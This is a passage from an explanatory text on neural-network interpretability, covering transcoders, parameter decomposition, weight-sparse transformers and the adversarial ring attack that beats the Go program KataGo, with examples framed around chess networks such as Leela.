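where TC is the transcoder and the double bars give the largest difference in any single number of the output. An average error can hide a large mistake on a rare input, but this condition can't. Verification software can prove an upper bound on the smallest δ that works, and a search for bad inputs gives a lower bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in the later layers, so the dictionaries themselves become less accurate there and the proofs aren't merely too cautious.

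Training an autoencoder to meet this condition reduced the proven bound by about 90% in GPT-2's layer 6. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of its 20 most active entries would stay the same under small changes to the input. They suspect the language model is partly responsible, since its next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. Changes in a dictionary's entries are a fault in the dictionary only if the network's computation stays the same.

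The test is hard to repeat in chess because chess positions have no equivalent of synonyms. Removing the g2 pawn changed Leela's entries and its preferred move, as expected if the pawn matters. Mirror images could serve instead. Once neither side can castle, reflecting the board from left to right doesn't change the game, so an entry for rook defence on g7 should also respond on b7 in the reflected position.

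Even a δ of zero wouldn't prove that the transcoder and the MLP use the same mechanism, since both could compute the same function by different steps. Testing whether they do requires a network whose parts are already known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built one for this purpose in *Sparse Transformer*. It is a small language model trained on children's stories, with five layers and 8,192 neurons in each MLP. Top-K inside each MLP keeps only eight of these neurons active at a time.

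This makes the neurons much easier to interpret. A language model described 100 of them from the texts that activated them most, then used each description to predict which new texts would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary network that modelled the stories equally well. Because the MLP's output is a sum of eight known directions, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, a dictionary method that works as intended should recover those directions.

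Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 entries and eight active at a time. For every real neuron, they found the entry with the most similar output direction and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Method | Average similarity to the real neurons | Error in the predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.465 | 3.8% |
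| Transcoder | 0.709 | 1.0% |

The best match among 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24 in this network, so chance doesn't explain either method's score. The transcoder did better even though it had the harder task of predicting the output without receiving it. Its structure matches the MLP's, which could have given it an unfair advantage. But it also did better when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active entries or the way of selecting them.

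This result also shows that a transcoder can predict an MLP's output almost perfectly without recovering all of the MLP's parts. This transcoder reproduced 99% of the variation in the output, but the average similarity between its entries and the neurons they should match was 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45°. That average could include some perfect matches as well as neurons that the transcoder missed completely. The dictionaries for Leela predict its outputs less accurately, and nobody knows the true parts they should match.

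Korznikov and colleagues then compressed the same MLP from 8,192 neurons into an ordinary MLP with 1,024. The new neurons were polysemantic. One combined the functions of four unrelated original neurons, including one for parts of the body and another for expressions of time. On average, about 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of what each new neuron did, and only about 20 new neurons took on 80% of each original neuron's function. Training a transcoder on this compressed MLP would more closely match conditions in Leela, and researchers could still compare the transcoder's entries with the original neurons.

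## Inspecting the weights themselves

A dictionary for Leela describes the network's activations on the positions the researchers sampled, while the weights determine what the network would do on every position, including ones no game has reached.

Ordinary games couldn't show whether the invented neuron S responds to the bishop pair or to any two bishops, but its weights can, without anyone setting up a position with two light-squared bishops. Suppose S takes the board as its direct input, with a weight of 1 for the player's own bishop on every square and an offset of −1. Its activation is then ReLU(number of bishops − 1). Two light-squared bishops activate it as strongly as a bishop pair, so its label should be "two bishops".

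### Reading a neuron through known directions

Weights are this easy to read only in a layer that takes the board as input, as in Tesauro's backgammon network.

Researchers who already know the direction for a fact about the board can multiply it, entry by entry, by the input weights of a neuron in a later layer and add the products. For example, if the running sum has three numbers and the neuron's input weights are (2, −1, 1.5), a direction (a, b, c) gives 2a − b + 1.5c.

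| Fact | Direction | Product with the neuron's weights |
|---|---|---|
| D1 is the opponent's | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 2.5 |
| E2 is the player's | (0, −1, 0) | 1 |
| A1 is empty | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0 |

The neuron responds to the first two facts but not the third, even though two of its three weights apply to numbers that change when A1 is empty.

Wen and co-authors did this for Othello-GPT with directions from probes for the state of each square, the last move and the discs it turned over. They listed the facts with large products for each neuron and checked whether their decision trees relied on the same facts. They measured the share of the list that a tree used, and the share of all facts in either the list or the tree that were in both. If the list has four facts and a tree uses three of them plus one other, these shares are 3/4 and 3/5. The trees matched the weights better on both measures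 than weighted sums or an older rule-learning program did.

The products don't show how the facts combine. When three facts each have a product of 1, a neuron with an offset of −2 responds only if all three are true, while a neuron with an offset of 0 responds if any of them is. The method also depends on activations, since the probe directions come from them. The list leaves out anything a neuron detects for which nobody has trained a probe.

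### Why depth makes this harder

In a network without ReLUs, one could multiply the weights of successive layers and read the product like the weights of a first layer. A ReLU prevents this. Suppose an input x passes through a weight of 2, an offset of −1, a ReLU, and then a weight of 3, giving 3 × ReLU(2x − 1). Raising x from 1 to 2 adds 6 to the output, but raising it from 0 to 0.4 adds nothing. The effective weight is 6 or 0 depending on the input, so no single number describes the connection.

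The number of routes also grows quickly with depth. A channel in AlphaZero can affect a channel three convolutions later through 256 × 256 = 65,536 routes, even without counting different board squares separately. With five convolutions, there are more than four billion routes.

A network can be described by writing down what every neuron computes from every other. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) accept that such a description would be perfectly accurate, but they object that it would be needlessly long and that its components would be polysemantic. These problems make the description unusable.

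### Splitting the weights into parts

Braun and colleagues propose to split the weights themselves, an approach called parameter decomposition. They want the parts to meet three requirements:

- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the network's original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few parts as possible for any one input.
- Simplicity: each part involves as little machinery as possible.

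A part can include weights from many neurons and several layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, a single part should hold that fact. Removing the part should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

The four weights in the earlier example, (1.5, −1.5, 2.5, −0.5), store answers of 1, −1 and 3 for position types A, B and C. They are the sum of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for A, (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for B and (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5) for C.

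Adding any four numbers to A's part and subtracting them from B's leaves the sum unchanged, so infinitely many splits are faithful. The choice between them has to be based on the positions.

We could instead treat each weight as its own part. These parts are as simple as possible, but type A uses all four. Their contributions to A's answer are 0.75, −0.75, 1.25 and −0.25. The first two cancel, so removing both leaves the answer at 1, while removing only the first lowers it to 0.25. If we only removed parts in bulk, we could therefore conclude that those two weights are unnecessary. We could also leave the vector whole. Every type would then need just one part, but we would learn nothing about how the vector works.

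A more deceptive split is a lookup table:

- For A: (2, 0, 0, 0)
- For B: (−2, 0, 0, 0)
- For C: (6, 0, 0, 0)
- Left over: (−4.5, −1.5, 2.5, −0.5)

The three parts that supply the answers have nothing to do with how the network produces its answers, even though they are very simple, the sum is right, and each type gets the correct answer from one part. Putting an unneeded part back shows the problem. On type A, adding B's part to A's changes the answer from 1 to 0. With the genuine parts, the answer stays the same because B's part contributes zero to type A. A good decomposition should therefore give the right output with the unneeded parts switched on or off in any combination.

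Even the genuine split saves nothing for type D, because type D overlaps with the other three types and needs all three parts.

### From toy networks to a language model

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method from Braun and colleagues, splits a network's weights into parts. It runs the network, uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output, and runs the network again with only the few parts that contributed most. Training then adjusts the parts to make the two outputs more alike. Penalties also keep the sum of the parts close to the original weights and favour parts of low rank. A part of rank one, the simplest kind, responds to one direction in a layer's input and changes the layer's output along one direction.

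They tested it on networks small enough that they had a good idea of the right answer. In the toy model that squeezes five features into two units, each part pointed almost exactly along the weights for one feature (cosine similarity 0.998) but was about 11% too short. A harder network computed 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so most neurons had to help with several. The method found a part for each function. Switching off half of the other parts barely changed a function's output, but switching off a set that included its own part did serious damage. Some parts also carried a piece of a second function, and this happened more often when the researchers divided the neurons between two layers.

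These results support the idea that a network can have separable parts even if its neurons are not separable. However, the researchers designed the networks themselves, and the smallest was hard to decompose without special adjustments.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three obstacles to scaling the method. Every part was as large as the whole network, so a thousand parts for Leela-CF would take 191 billion numbers. The method worked only for a narrow range of settings, including the number of parts to keep, which nobody would know in advance for a real network. It also relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what would happen if a part were removed.

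Their replacement splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,536 weights, like those in Leela-CF's MLPs, each part takes 2,560 numbers to describe, compared with about 1.6 million for the full matrix. A small auxiliary network predicts how much each part matters for the current input, giving it a number g from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the part by a random number between g and 1, so a part with g = 1 stays intact, while a part with g = 0 can be scaled down by any amount or removed. The output must stay correct whichever random numbers are drawn, which penalises lookup tables like the one above.

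On the toy models of superposition, the stochastic method's parts now had almost exactly the right length as well as the right direction. The method also contradicted an earlier result for the network with 100 functions. The attribution-based method had divided the output weights into about 100 parts, one per function, but the stochastic method found 50 parts that were active together on almost any input, which amounts to one large part. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier division was wrong because the number of parts to keep was badly chosen. If researchers can be misled about a 50-neuron network they built themselves, a plausible decomposition of a chess network would need a lot of checking.

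*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a further difficulty in language models, where a part's importance can depend on the rest of the sequence. In a sentence about a river bank and a bank manager, predicting importance from each word separately could give both uses of "bank" the same score, even if only one matters for the next word. The same problem would arise in Leela, which treats squares as tokens, because two knights may differ greatly in importance.

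Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split only the matrices, which hold about 28 million of those weights, and left out the tables that convert words to numbers and back. In addition to using random removals, they trained against an adversary, a procedure that searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded parts whose partial removal does the most harm.

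They also added a penalty on parts that are active too often, because a rank-one part isn't necessarily simple. In the four-weight example, the whole vector already has rank one. Suppose there are 300 positions, 100 of each type. Each position has one active part whether the vector is kept whole or split into three, so counting active parts can't distinguish the two descriptions. The new penalty multiplies each part's activity by the logarithm (to base 2) of one plus its total activity. The penalty per position is 8.2 for the whole vector and 6.7 for the three parts, so it favours the split.

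The method had 38,912 parts available and used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in the text. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). In the transcoders they compared, the number of entries in use kept rising as the dictionaries grew. The method's stable count is evidence that its parts reflect something about the network and not just the size of the dictionary.

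How well the parts reproduce the model depends on which of them are present.

| Parts present | Prediction error (original: 2.71) | Share of the original training that reaches this error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the parts with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |

As the last column shows, a description that keeps only the needed parts performs like the original model did about an eighth of the way through training, so the differences in error matter more than their size suggests.

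The adversary's results are more worrying. After 20 search steps, it could shift the model's predictions by 0.83 in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. After 320 steps, it could shift them by 40.2, using only parts that the method had marked as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance is desirable, since an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from circuits that hardly matter, but they say they don't know how much resistance is enough.

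In one experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the weights directly. They took a rank-one part that mattered on the first character of emoticons, such as a colon, and replaced its writing direction with the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with less damage elsewhere. With ten examples, fine-tuning did less damage to nearby text but more to text in general. They say they chose this case because it looked easy.

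### A disagreement about larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue for using activations to decide which way of splitting a weight matrix is right. Their method pairs each part of the matrix with one feature in the activations, so that the two turn on and off together. The active parts must reproduce the matrix's own output, not just the network's final output.

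The two approaches were compared on single matrices from three language models. A language model was shown four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Adversarial decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
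| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

On the two larger models, the parts from the adversarial method were recognisable at chance level or barely above it. However, Cao and colleagues ran this rival method themselves, on models far larger than the one it was developed for, so some of the gap may come from how they set it up.

Their own method also gives up some of what made decomposition attractive. It drops the penalty that makes the parts sum to the original weights and the one that tests the parts by removing them separately, because these had mixed or harmful effects on the scores. Without these penalties, the lookup table for types A, B and C would pass the remaining tests, since each part produces the right output when it is the only one switched on. Editing experiments provide the evidence that their parts are more than a lookup table. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the parts tied to a chosen feature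 changed that feature, relative to others, 6.7 times as much as removing random parts did. For the adversarial method, the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

No published study appears to have applied any of these methods to a game-playing network. Size is no longer the obstacle, at least for AlphaZero's design, because its layers have fewer weights than the matrices of the four-layer language model. Bushnaq and colleagues say parameter decomposition can work on any architecture, although it has not yet been applied to convolutions. A rank-one part of a convolution would act on all 64 squares at once, and might matter on g7 but not on b2.

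A network that learned Othello or Sudoku would be a sensible place to start inspecting weights. Researchers already know many of the rules its neurons follow, so they could check whether the parts they find in the weights match those rules.

### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can also train a network to use few connections, so that there are fewer to untangle afterward. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained OpenAI language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. At that rate, a channel in AlphaZero would keep two or three of the 2,304 weights that feed it in each convolution.

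A penalty on squared weights can favour spreading one number across four identical units. A limit on the number of nonzero weights favours storing it in one unit, because the other three connections can then be used for something else.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that could perform each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. In the quotation mark circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The whole circuit has nine connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could check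 all of them.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and explains weights one at a time. It reports that this works for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers, far more than in ordinary ones, where the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits. Single weights and single neurons are therefore unreadable partly because of how people usually train networks.

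However, Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the model easier to read but worse at its task. A larger model improves both, but the researchers have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the sparse models, more complex tasks still involve concepts spread across several neurons that also do other work. A chess network trained this way would probably be weaker for the same amount of computation, and its circuits might not be the ones that Leela uses.

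### The flaw in KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any person. Researchers found its best-known weakness through play rather than by reading its weights. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, and those opponents won more than 97% of their games against it when it ran at superhuman settings.

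The opponents play Go badly by ordinary standards. They win by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which they then surround. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. People can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help.

Training on such positions helped against the original attack but didn't remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new opponent that won 91% of its games against a version of KataGo with this extra training. They also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a transformer in place of the convolutional network. New opponents beat those versions too, mostly with other forms of the same attack.

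One conjecture is that the network judges whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone, and that in a ring some of this information comes back around and is counted twice. The transformer's failure suggests that convolutions alone don't explain the mistake. No published account seems to trace the mistake to particular weights or units.

A probe could easily have missed this weakness. Suppose a probe for endangered groups is right in 99% of positions from ordinary games, and dangerous rings occur in one position in 10,000. The probe would score about 99% whether or not the network recognized when rings were in danger. If editing the probe's direction also changed KataGo's moves, that would be good evidence that the network stores and uses information about endangered groups, but not that this information covers every group.

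Some positions where a network has and uses a piece of knowledge are enough to show that the knowledge is present, but showing that a flaw is absent means ruling it out in all positions. Testing 100,000 random positions without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the network fails in fewer than about three in 100,000. But an opponent can deliberately steer every game towards one of those failures.

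Reading a mechanism can reveal a flaw of this kind. Gao and colleagues examined how one of their sparse models chooses between one and two brackets to close a nested Python list. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average exceeds a cut-off. If the cut-off were 0.1, two opening brackets among ten symbols would pass, with an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 symbols would fail, with an average of 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

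They found this flaw because they had a complete account of a small mechanism, which took about a day's work for one task. Ruling out flaws in the same way requires an account that includes everything important, and it is easy to leave out too much. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how their language model closes an angle bracket. When they switched off every part of the model outside their 158-part circuit, removing the circuit's attention outputs in layer 1 left the probability of the right bracket near 1, as though those outputs played no role. Removing the same outputs from the full model cut the probability from 0.547 to 0.015.
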